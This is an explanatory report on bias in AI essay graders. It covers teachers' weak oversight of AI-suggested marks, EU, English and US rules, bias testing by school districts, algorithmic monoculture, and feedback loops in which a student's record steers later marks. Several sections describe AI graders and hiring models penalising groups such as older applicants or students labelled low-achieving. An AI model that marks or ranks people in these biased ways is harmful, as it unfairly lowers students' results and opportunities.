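The usual safeguard for AI marking is a teacher who reads the suggested mark and comment and can change them before the student sees them. Teachers catch many obvious mistakes this way. But in the best experiment so far, they corrected an unfairly harsh mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it. No experiment has yet shown whether teachers catch bias against a group of students. European law will require developers to look for such bias starting in December 2027.

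### Why bias is harder to see than error

A teacher can find an error by comparing a mark with the essay, but bias is a pattern across many students, and each biased mark may look reasonable. If an AI grader gives an English learner's essay a 3 and the teacher would have given it a 4, the teacher may assume the difference is ordinary disagreement between markers.

In a class of 30 with five English learners, an AI grader that wrongly deducts one point from 30% of English learners' essays would lower their scores by 0.3 points on average. The teacher would see one or two scores that look slightly low. If the grader's errors have an SD of 0.8 points, even perfectly re-marking the whole class would reliably detect only gaps of about 1.1 points or more. Detecting the 0.3-point gap would take about 400 essays. A teacher with 150 students could collect that many over a few assignments, but would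 have to mark every essay without looking at the AI's score, which defeats the purpose of the tool.

Teacher review, like double marking, can't remove a bias that the teacher and the AI grader share. If a school hides names from the software but a teacher who knows the student then adjusts the mark, the marking is no longer blind.

People may also defer to software because it is software, which researchers call automation bias. Education Week (2025) describes a report that warns teachers about this bias.

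### Harsh marks with an AI label

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) measured this tendency in 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's five answers and a list of which were right, so working out the fair mark took only arithmetic. The teachers also saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a colleague or an AI system, before giving their own. The suggested mark was too harsh when four answers were right (a fair mark of 8) and too lenient when only one was (a fair mark of 2).

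| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (harsh) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 (lenient) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark. When the mark was harsh, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points (22%), after the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers, subjects and areas. Without those adjustments, the difference between the two raw averages was 0.20 points (14%).

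When the mark was lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise, with plausible values from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark to 0.41 points further away. On its own, it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

The wrong suggested mark affected teachers' marking more than the label saying who had supposedly given it. Whatever the label, about half to two-thirds of the three-point error remained in the teachers' final marks, although they had the right answers in front of them. Some of this may be ordinary leniency toward a weak student, which the study could not rule out because no group of teachers marked the work without a suggestion.

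The AI label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. According to The Hechinger Report, Victoria Yaneva of the National Board of Medical Examiners similarly said that people enthusiastic about AI are more likely than sceptics to miss its errors. If so, the teacher who persuaded a school to adopt an AI grader may be the wrong person to check it.

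Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the effect itself, because teachers rated the grader only after they had marked the work, and in both versions they rated the AI as less able than a colleague.

The experiment didn't vary who the student was, so it can't show whether teachers correct wrong marks less readily for some groups. It is still relevant to bias, because a penalty for informal or second-language English is a harsh error, and teachers corrected harsh errors less when they thought an AI had made them. Most biases measured in AI graders are also much smaller than three points out of ten, and teachers have no list of fair marks for essays. That ambiguity might instead make teachers think harder for themselves, a possibility Goulas and colleagues leave open.

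Warning teachers that an AI grader can make mistakes might help them catch biased marks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment outside education in which people classified samples with help from a biased AI. Of those who had been told that it could make mistakes, 93% said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. However, people who notice an error may not correct it. The people who followed the biased advice most also tended to find it most helpful, so teachers' satisfaction with a grader is poor evidence that it is fair.

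### The experiment that adds names

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered an experiment in which 3,000 teachers would each mark one real handwritten script with a randomly chosen student name on it. A thousand would work alone, a thousand would have an ordinary chatbot, and a thousand an assistant that the researchers had trained to give either fair or harsh advice. Comparing the gap in marks between names across these groups would show whether AI help shrinks or widens teachers' own bias.

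The experiment was due to end on 10 July 2026, but the team does not appear to have published any results. On 21 August, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* still listed the effect of AI on teachers' biases among the researchers' future projects.

Even good results may not settle the question. With two names and about 500 teachers per name in each group, the usual calculation suggests the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two groups in the gap in marks between names only if that difference were at least about 0.25 standard deviations (SD) of teachers' marks. In most of the earlier experiments on people, names moved marks by 0.10 SD or less, so AI could remove or double a bias of that size without the experiment detecting the change.

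Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a related trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, which tests whether a one-sentence explanation helps teachers reject wrong AI marks. The trial doesn't vary students' names.

### How often teachers change AI comments

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 comments that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 drafted on short answers, mainly in chemistry and computing. Teachers sent 78% of them to students unchanged. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a comment, while the tenth who edited most changed about two-thirds or more of theirs.

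The teachers were not necessarily careless, because they had already made the main judgement by labelling each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the model wrote a comment to match. Their edits are more worrying. A student whose comment leaves out useful criticism needs a teacher to add it, but the teachers mostly shortened comments, from an average of 48 words to 41, and the share that offered explanations or strategies fell from 60% to 48%.

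In a UK trial of an AI maths tutor, 17 human tutors read every message before it went out and approved a similar share, more than 76%, with at most a character or two changed (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025).

Teachers can check more actively if the software makes checking easy. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) tested the tool FeedbackWriter in an undergraduate economics course. The AI judged whether each essay met each criterion in a detailed rubric and highlighted the sentences it based each judgement on. The tool added a comment only if a teaching assistant chose it. The 11 assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements, or nearly three per essay. They said they made up their own minds first and used the AI as a second opinion.

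This design should also help teachers notice criticism the AI has withheld. A teacher who reads a finished comment sees only the faults it mentions and has to return to the essay to find any others. In a list of every criterion, a missed fault appears as a criterion wrongly marked "met". But checking this carefully took the assistants about as long per essay as grading without the AI, so schools that adopt a grader to cut teachers' workload are unlikely to get this much checking.

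The assistants also preferred an AI that was too strict to one that was too lenient, because a false criticism is easier to spot than a missing one. That makes sense for comments on a draft, but the Greek results suggest that in marking, strict errors are the ones that go uncorrected because people trust the software. None of these studies of comments was designed to test whether teachers' edits remove bias.

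### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats many AI graders as "high-risk", a class whose developers must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias. The duty falls mainly on the developer, not on the teacher who reviews the marks. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples of where the line falls:

| Tool | Status |
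|---|---|
| Proposes grades for work that counts towards a final evaluation | High-risk |
| Gives students regular reports, which teachers also use to decide final grades | High-risk |
| Corrects the errors of people learning a language by choice, with no certificate | Not high-risk |
| Supports students with dyslexia or ADHD but doesn't determine grades | Not high-risk |
| Flags unusual patterns in teachers' marking for a person to investigate | Exempt |

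On this reading, a tool that only comments on drafts or tutors students can fall outside the class. The evidence that identity changes AI output is stronger for comments than for marks, so the law is likely to offer the least protection where bias is best documented. The exemption in the last row is useful because it leaves schools free to look for patterns that individual teachers can't see.

A school can't avoid the rules for high-risk AI systems by having a teacher approve every mark. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change a system's class. Human involvement is one of the requirements that high-risk systems must meet.

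General chatbots complicate this because their developers didn't build them specifically for marking. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that uses such a system for a high-risk purpose can take on the developer's duties, so a school that officially adopts a chatbot for marking may become responsible for testing it.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved the date for education to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. One reason the legislators gave was that the technical standards for meeting the rules were late. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

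#### England

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, told exam boards in September 2023 that they could not use AI as the only marker. According to Tes' *Exams*, this was because the rules require human judgement, and because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the marking unfair. AI may still support human markers, and the exam board AQA planned to try it as a check on their marking. In January 2026, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSE and A-level papers, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Ofqual updated its policy statement on AI (Ofqual, 2024) on 16 July 2026, so exam boards should check the current wording.

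These rules protect students in national exams. They don't cover a teacher who marks homework with a chatbot.

#### The United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. It applies whether a person or a program gives the mark, but it doesn't specifically require anyone to test the program first. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. A family whose child lost marks because an AI grader penalises second-language phrasing would struggle to win, since the school probably didn't intend the penalty.

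The US Department of Education's 2025 guidelines on AI did not directly address bias in AI teacher tools, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025).

### Testing before a school buys

The EU rules are a year away and US civil rights law has no specific duty to test, so the school district buying the system is in the best position to demand a test for bias. It can collect enough marks to see a pattern, and it has the most influence over a company before it signs the contract. It can't rely on published research instead, because a review described by The Hechinger Report covered roughly 250 studies of AI-generated test questions and scoring, and only one examined bias against particular students.

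Chalkbeat reported that outside testers found racial bias in the behaviour plans that AI teacher tools wrote for students, but the companies said they could not reproduce it. The disagreement could come from chance differences between runs, a change of model, or a real bias that the companies' own checks missed. If buyer and seller agree in advance on the prompts, model version and number of runs, either side can repeat the test.

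Cost is a fair objection to tests that need human marks, but a weak one to counterfactual tests, which need none. At the prices Sunkavalli paid in the study of Brazilian essays, the 1,880 AI marks in the earlier example would cost about $8. A larger model might cost several times more, which is still little for a district.

A benchmark comparison is expensive because people have to mark the essays. In the FeedbackWriter trial, an expert needed more than 13 hours to judge 60 essays on 35 criteria each, or about 13 minutes per essay. At that pace, two raters would need about 97 hours to mark enough essays to detect a 0.3-point gap between two groups, and about 870 hours for a 0.1-point gap. One overall score per essay would be quicker, but a small school still couldn't afford the comparison. Developers should pay for it, or districts could share the cost instead of each testing the same product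 separately.

Access is a harder problem because a school can submit essays to a product but usually can't see the full prompt or stop the company from changing the model the following week. A contract can require a test account with the same settings as the classroom version, notice of updates and the right to test again. A single school has little power to insist on these terms, which is another reason for districts to buy together. A company that runs its own test could publish only the flattering results, so the buyer should choose the essays.

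Comparing groups raises a privacy problem, because a school must know who belongs to each group, and records of race or disability are sensitive. A counterfactual test largely avoids this because it uses invented names and labels, and the essays can come from a public collection. For comparisons that need real records, the Digital Omnibus widened the legal permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The permission had covered developers of high-risk systems and now also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as other AI tools, but only in exceptional cases where the data is strictly necessary.

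Even then, the company doesn't need the records. The district can send it essays labeled with code numbers, then match the returned marks to students' records on its own computers.

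## What happens when one biased system marks many students many times?

A biased teacher affects a few classes a year, but a biased AI grader affects every student whose school uses it and may mark the same student for years. Even a small shift in marks can then push many students below the pass mark. The harm to one student can also grow over time, because the same bias recurs in mark after mark and a low mark can change what teachers and software offer the student next.

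### A small shift at a pass mark

Suppose an AI grader marks one group 0.1 SD too low, about the size of the penalty for Turkish names in the German experiment. If the group's marks follow a bell curve and half the group would pass with fair marking, everyone who should have passed by less than 0.1 SD now fails. That is about 4% of the group, or 4,000 students in every 100,000.

| Cut-off | Share of the group above it with fair marks | Share above it after the shift | Students who lose out per 100,000 |
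|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark 1 SD below the group's average | 84.1% | 81.6% | 2,500 |
| Pass mark at the median | 50.0% | 46.0% | 4,000 |
| Top grade for the best 10% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 1,600 |

The shift changes the most results at the grade boundary with the most marks near it. Fewer students lose a top grade than lose a pass, but about one in six of those who had earned a top grade lose it.

A thousand teachers who each marked the group 0.1 SD too low would fail as many students as a single system with the same bias. If instead some teachers were harsh on the group and others generous, and their biases averaged out to zero, individual students would still get unfair marks, but the group's average mark would not change. When a single grader marks everyone, its bias affects the whole group because there are no other markers to offset it.

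### The same bias every year

The same logic applies to one student over time. Suppose eight teachers mark a student over her school career, and their biases against her group vary independently with an SD of 0.2 points. The SD of her average bias is then:

*0.2 ÷ √8 = 0.07 points*

If one model marks everything instead, and its bias comes from the same distribution as the teachers', the SD of the student's average bias stays at 0.2. The expected bias is the same in both cases, but the model's bias affects every mark, so it doesn't average out as the teachers' biases do. The chance that her average bias is at least 0.2 points worse than expected is about 16% with the model and 0.2% with the eight teachers. An unusually generous model is just as likely as an unusually harsh one.

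The example assumes that teachers' biases are independent, and a study of about 3,000 sixth-graders in Tel Aviv gives some support for this. Lavy and Sand (2018), in *On the Origins of Gender Gaps in Human Capital*, measured each teacher's gender bias by comparing the teacher's marks with scores on a blind national test. The biases in maths and Hebrew had a correlation of 0.49 when one teacher taught a class both subjects, and 0.21, which could be chance, when two teachers split them. If teachers' biases did have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because teachers share a culture, the SD of the eight-teacher average would rise from 0.07 to 0.11, which is still not much more than half the model's.

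The example also assumes that the model stays the same for eight years, which no current model will. If each update gave the model a new, independent bias, those biases would average out as the teachers' do. But successive versions from one company probably share much of their training, so their biases may not be independent. The tests of updates described earlier measured changes in overall marks, not in the gaps between groups, so nobody can yet say how much protection updates give.

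### What biased teachers do to students' futures

Three studies have followed students for years after a biased teacher marked them. All three examine gender bias, measured by the gap between teachers' marks and blind scores.

*Boys Lag Behind* (Terrier, 2020) studied 35 French middle schools, where maths teachers gave sixth-grade girls marks 6% higher than boys'. Students ended up with more or less biased teachers largely by chance. According to excerpts from the paper published by the psychologist Stewart-Williams, having a teacher 1 SD more biased against boys reduced boys' progress relative to girls' by 0.123 SD in maths and 0.106 SD in French by the end of middle school. It also made girls 3.6 percentage points more likely, relative to boys, to choose a science track. The bias accounted for 6% of boys' decline relative to girls in maths. The 2016 working paper had put that share at 21%,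 so the share seems less reliable than the individual effects.

In Tel Aviv, the effects lasted more than six years. Lavy and Sand studied students in Israeli primary schools, which assign students to classes at random. A teacher 1 SD more biased towards boys raised boys' later blind scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD and lowered girls' by up to 0.05 SD. Boys became 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to earn the diploma that university admission requires, and girls 2 to 4 points less likely. Maths teachers who favoured boys also led more boys to complete advanced maths and science courses.

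*The Short- and the Long-Run Impact of Gender-Biased Teachers* (Lavy and Megalokonomou, 2024) followed more than 400 teachers in 21 Greek high schools across an average of 16 classes each. Teachers who favoured boys in one class tended to favour them in others, so the bias belonged to the teacher rather than to a particular group of students. This let the researchers measure a teacher's bias in some classes and its effects in another. An 11th-grade teacher 1 SD more biased towards boys raised boys' scores on the next year's national exams in core subjects by 0.09 SD and lowered girls' by 0.10 SD. Girls also became 4 percentage points less likely to study that subject at university, while boys' choices barely changed.

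Biased teachers in Greece were also less effective overall. Poor teaching alone can't explain the results, because it should hold back both boys and girls, but the effects on them went in opposite directions.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to an AI grader. A teacher who marks boys generously may also call on them more often and give them longer to answer. Lavy and Sand treat the gap in marks as a proxy for all such behaviour. In the working paper, Terrier (2016) notes that the French data can't fully separate the effects of biased marks, assessments (such as homework) that suit one gender, and behaviour in class. Software that only returns marks can produce just the first of these, so its lasting effects are probably smaller, though an AI tutor that talks with a student every day is closer to a teacher.

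The harm from repeated exposure may also not add up year by year. In France, a second year with the same biased teacher did not slow boys' relative progress any further, and a bias in one subject did not spread to others. If AI marking works the same way, eight years with a biased grader would not do eight times the harm of one year. But French students who left a biased maths teacher's class usually got a different teacher, and the study could not show what happens when a student faces the same bias in every subject.

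### Similar models in every school

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem, mostly in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term algorithmic monoculture for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. One worry is that an applicant whom the algorithm ranks low gets rejected everywhere. The paper models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own judgement or a more accurate shared ranking. Each firm does better by choosing the ranking, but if both choose it, the two people hired can be worse on average than if both had used their own judgement.

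This happens because the second firm has to take the ranking's next choice, even when that choice is a mistake, while a firm with an independent opinion might spot a strong candidate the ranking had placed too low. The result holds only when the shared ranking is better by a limited margin, because a nearly perfect ranking would pick the right people for both firms. Two scholarship panels that send the same essays to the same AI grader are in much the same position.

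*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compares how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. If two graders each wrongly fail 20% of essays, chance alone would have both wrongly fail the same 4%. If both wrongly fail the same 12%, the ratio is 3, meaning their errors overlap three times as often as chance would predict. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than chance would predict.

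Building different systems on one shared model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Training only a new final layer produced more shared failures than retraining the whole model. Many school products add little more than a prompt to a general chatbot, which changes the model even less, so they probably share most of its failures. Sparks reports that the four models in the Stanford study commonly underlie tools such as MagicSchool and SchoolAI, so two schools can buy different products and get much the same grader.

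Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies.

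In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen LLM to pick the top quarter of the same applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't all error. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

A newer test separates shared bias from shared good judgement. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open-weight models, all released in 2025 or later, choose between pairs of job applicants for 76 occupations. They ran two versions of each model, the base model and one further trained as an assistant. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

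The further training raised the excluded share from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the rise came from the models agreeing about skills, job titles and degrees, which is what an employer would want. But the models' biases also became more alike. Eight of the ten became more biased against older applicants, and the excluded share was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for those under 40.

In schoolwork, unlike hiring, one grader usually marks each piece. The nearest equivalent to being rejected by every employer is losing marks for the way you write in every subject, every year and at every school. No study of student work has yet measured this, but it is plausible because the hiring tests found the same kind of bias in models from ten companies, though no one had intended it.

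### Does variety let more students through?

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, though using different algorithms changes which ten. A single algorithm is also not always more likely to shut out a whole group, because many algorithms that each rank the group fairly low can together shut it out too.

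Their argument fits university places and scholarships, which are fixed in number. As their own reasoning implies, it fits a pass mark less well, because any number of students can pass. For example, a student whose work is exactly at the standard may be allowed to resit twice. If three independent markers are each as likely to pass her as fail her, she has a 12.5% chance of failing all three attempts. If one model marks all three and consistently marks her style down, she may fail every time.

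Having different markers also helps weaker students, sometimes unfairly. Someone whose work has only a 20% chance of passing with any one marker has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts with different markers. A school that wants every pass to mean the same thing has a reason to prefer one consistent marker, if that marker is fair.

### When a mark becomes a label

A biased mark does more damage when it enters a student's record and that record is included in the next prompt. Suppose an AI grader gives an eighth-grader 3s for essays that deserve 4s, and the school's platform files her as a low achiever. That label can change the feedback she gets. In an example Sparks gives from the Stanford study, an essay got a suggestion to address counterarguments when its writer was labeled "high-achieving," but spelling corrections and a rewrite of one unclear sentence when the writer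 was labeled as struggling.

If this happens all year, the eighth-grader gets little help with counterarguments, and by spring her essays may really deserve a 3, which would make the label accurate. A benchmark comparison would then show nothing wrong, because blind human raters would also give her essays a 3.

Marks can also feed on earlier marks directly. A simple model is:

*new mark = fair mark + bias + k × (previous mark − fair mark)*

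Here *k* is how strongly the record influences the new mark, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose the bias is −0.1 points, *k* is 0.5 and the record starts out accurate. The first mark is 0.1 too low, the second 0.15 and the third 0.175, and the error levels off at 0.2, twice the original bias. In general, the error levels off at *bias ÷ (1 − k)*. With the same *k*, a one-off mistake halves with each new mark and soon becomes negligible. The loop therefore does most harm when the grader is biased in the same direction every time.

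Nobody appears to have measured *k* for an AI grader or followed a full loop in a school. For human markers, *k* is certainly above zero, since experiments show that information such as a student's poor earlier work shifts the marks they give. In software, the size of the effect will depend on what the platform passes to the model.

Decisions based on the marks extend the loop beyond the software. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes monoculture as a bottleneck, a single point that people must get past to reach many different opportunities. A middle school mark can be a bottleneck because it may decide which maths set a student joins, and so which topics she covers and which exams she can take. If a marking error leaves her 0.1 points short of the cutoff for a set, she may never sit the later tests that could have revealed it.

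Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher whom Sparks interviewed, has a habit that would weaken the loop. She avoids giving her AI writing coach background about particular students and asks for feedback on specific goals, such as writing four or five sentences instead of one to three. A goal like that no longer applies once the student meets it, whereas the label "low achiever" can stay in a record until someone thinks to remove it. Developers could similarly design software to store dated evidence of what a student wrote, and to mark each new essay before opening the record.

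### One system is easier to test and correct

The strongest counterargument is that teachers are biased too, and hardly anyone can find out which ones. Measuring the biases of some 400 teachers in the Greek study took nine years of data, including national exams that every student sat. Those biases had persisted from class to class, and nobody had corrected them. A school system would have to audit each teacher separately, and most teachers mark too few students for the results to mean much. An audit of one AI grader covers every student it marks, and its counterfactual tests are easy to run.

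Developers can also correct an automated grader faster than schools can change how teachers mark. If the grader takes marks off for missing articles, a developer can change how it scores grammar, test the change, and apply it to every school the next day. Schools that have kept the essays can have them marked again. A school system that found the same habit in a third of its teachers would have to persuade each of them to stop, and the evidence that bias training changes marking is weak.

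Schools can also test several models and choose the least biased, which they can't do with staff. Suppose five models have independent biases with an SD of 0.2 points. A district that tests all five and picks the one closest to zero would typically end up with a bias of about 0.03 points, if its audit were exact. Real audits have a margin of error, and models share biases, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, testing lets a buyer avoid the bad draw in the averaging example.

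Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that when one algorithm makes every hiring decision, investigators can trace an unfair pattern to its source. If many algorithms interact, the pattern may come from the mix of algorithms and from who chose first.

An AI grader should be compared with the marking students get now. If teachers mark a group 0.10 SD too low on average and an AI grader marks it 0.05 SD too low, switching to the AI would prevent about 2,000 wrong fails per 100,000 students in that group at a median pass mark. The group would be better off even though the AI's bias would apply uniformly and students couldn't escape it.

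This advantage exists only if someone runs the audit, and an audit detects only the biases it tests for. The assistants that Bone and colleagues tested tended to favour Black and female applicants, so a check limited to race and gender would have missed the penalty for age. In schools, an audit might similarly miss a penalty for a regional dialect. Bone and colleagues conclude that testing models one at a time isn't enough, and that regulators should also measure how much different firms' biases overlap. For schools, that would mean running the same essays through all the main products and checking whether the same students lose marks each time.

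When many classrooms use the same grading system, a badly designed fix for bias would reach all of them as quickly as a good one. Developers can limit the damage by trying a change on a sample of schools first.

Auditors also need people who still mark independently. If teachers see the AI's suggested mark before giving their own, their marks will drift towards it, and after a few years the human scores used to check the AI will partly reflect the AI's own marks. The blind human sample in Texas guards against this. A school system that moves most of its marking to one model would need to take such a sample every year, even when nothing seems wrong.
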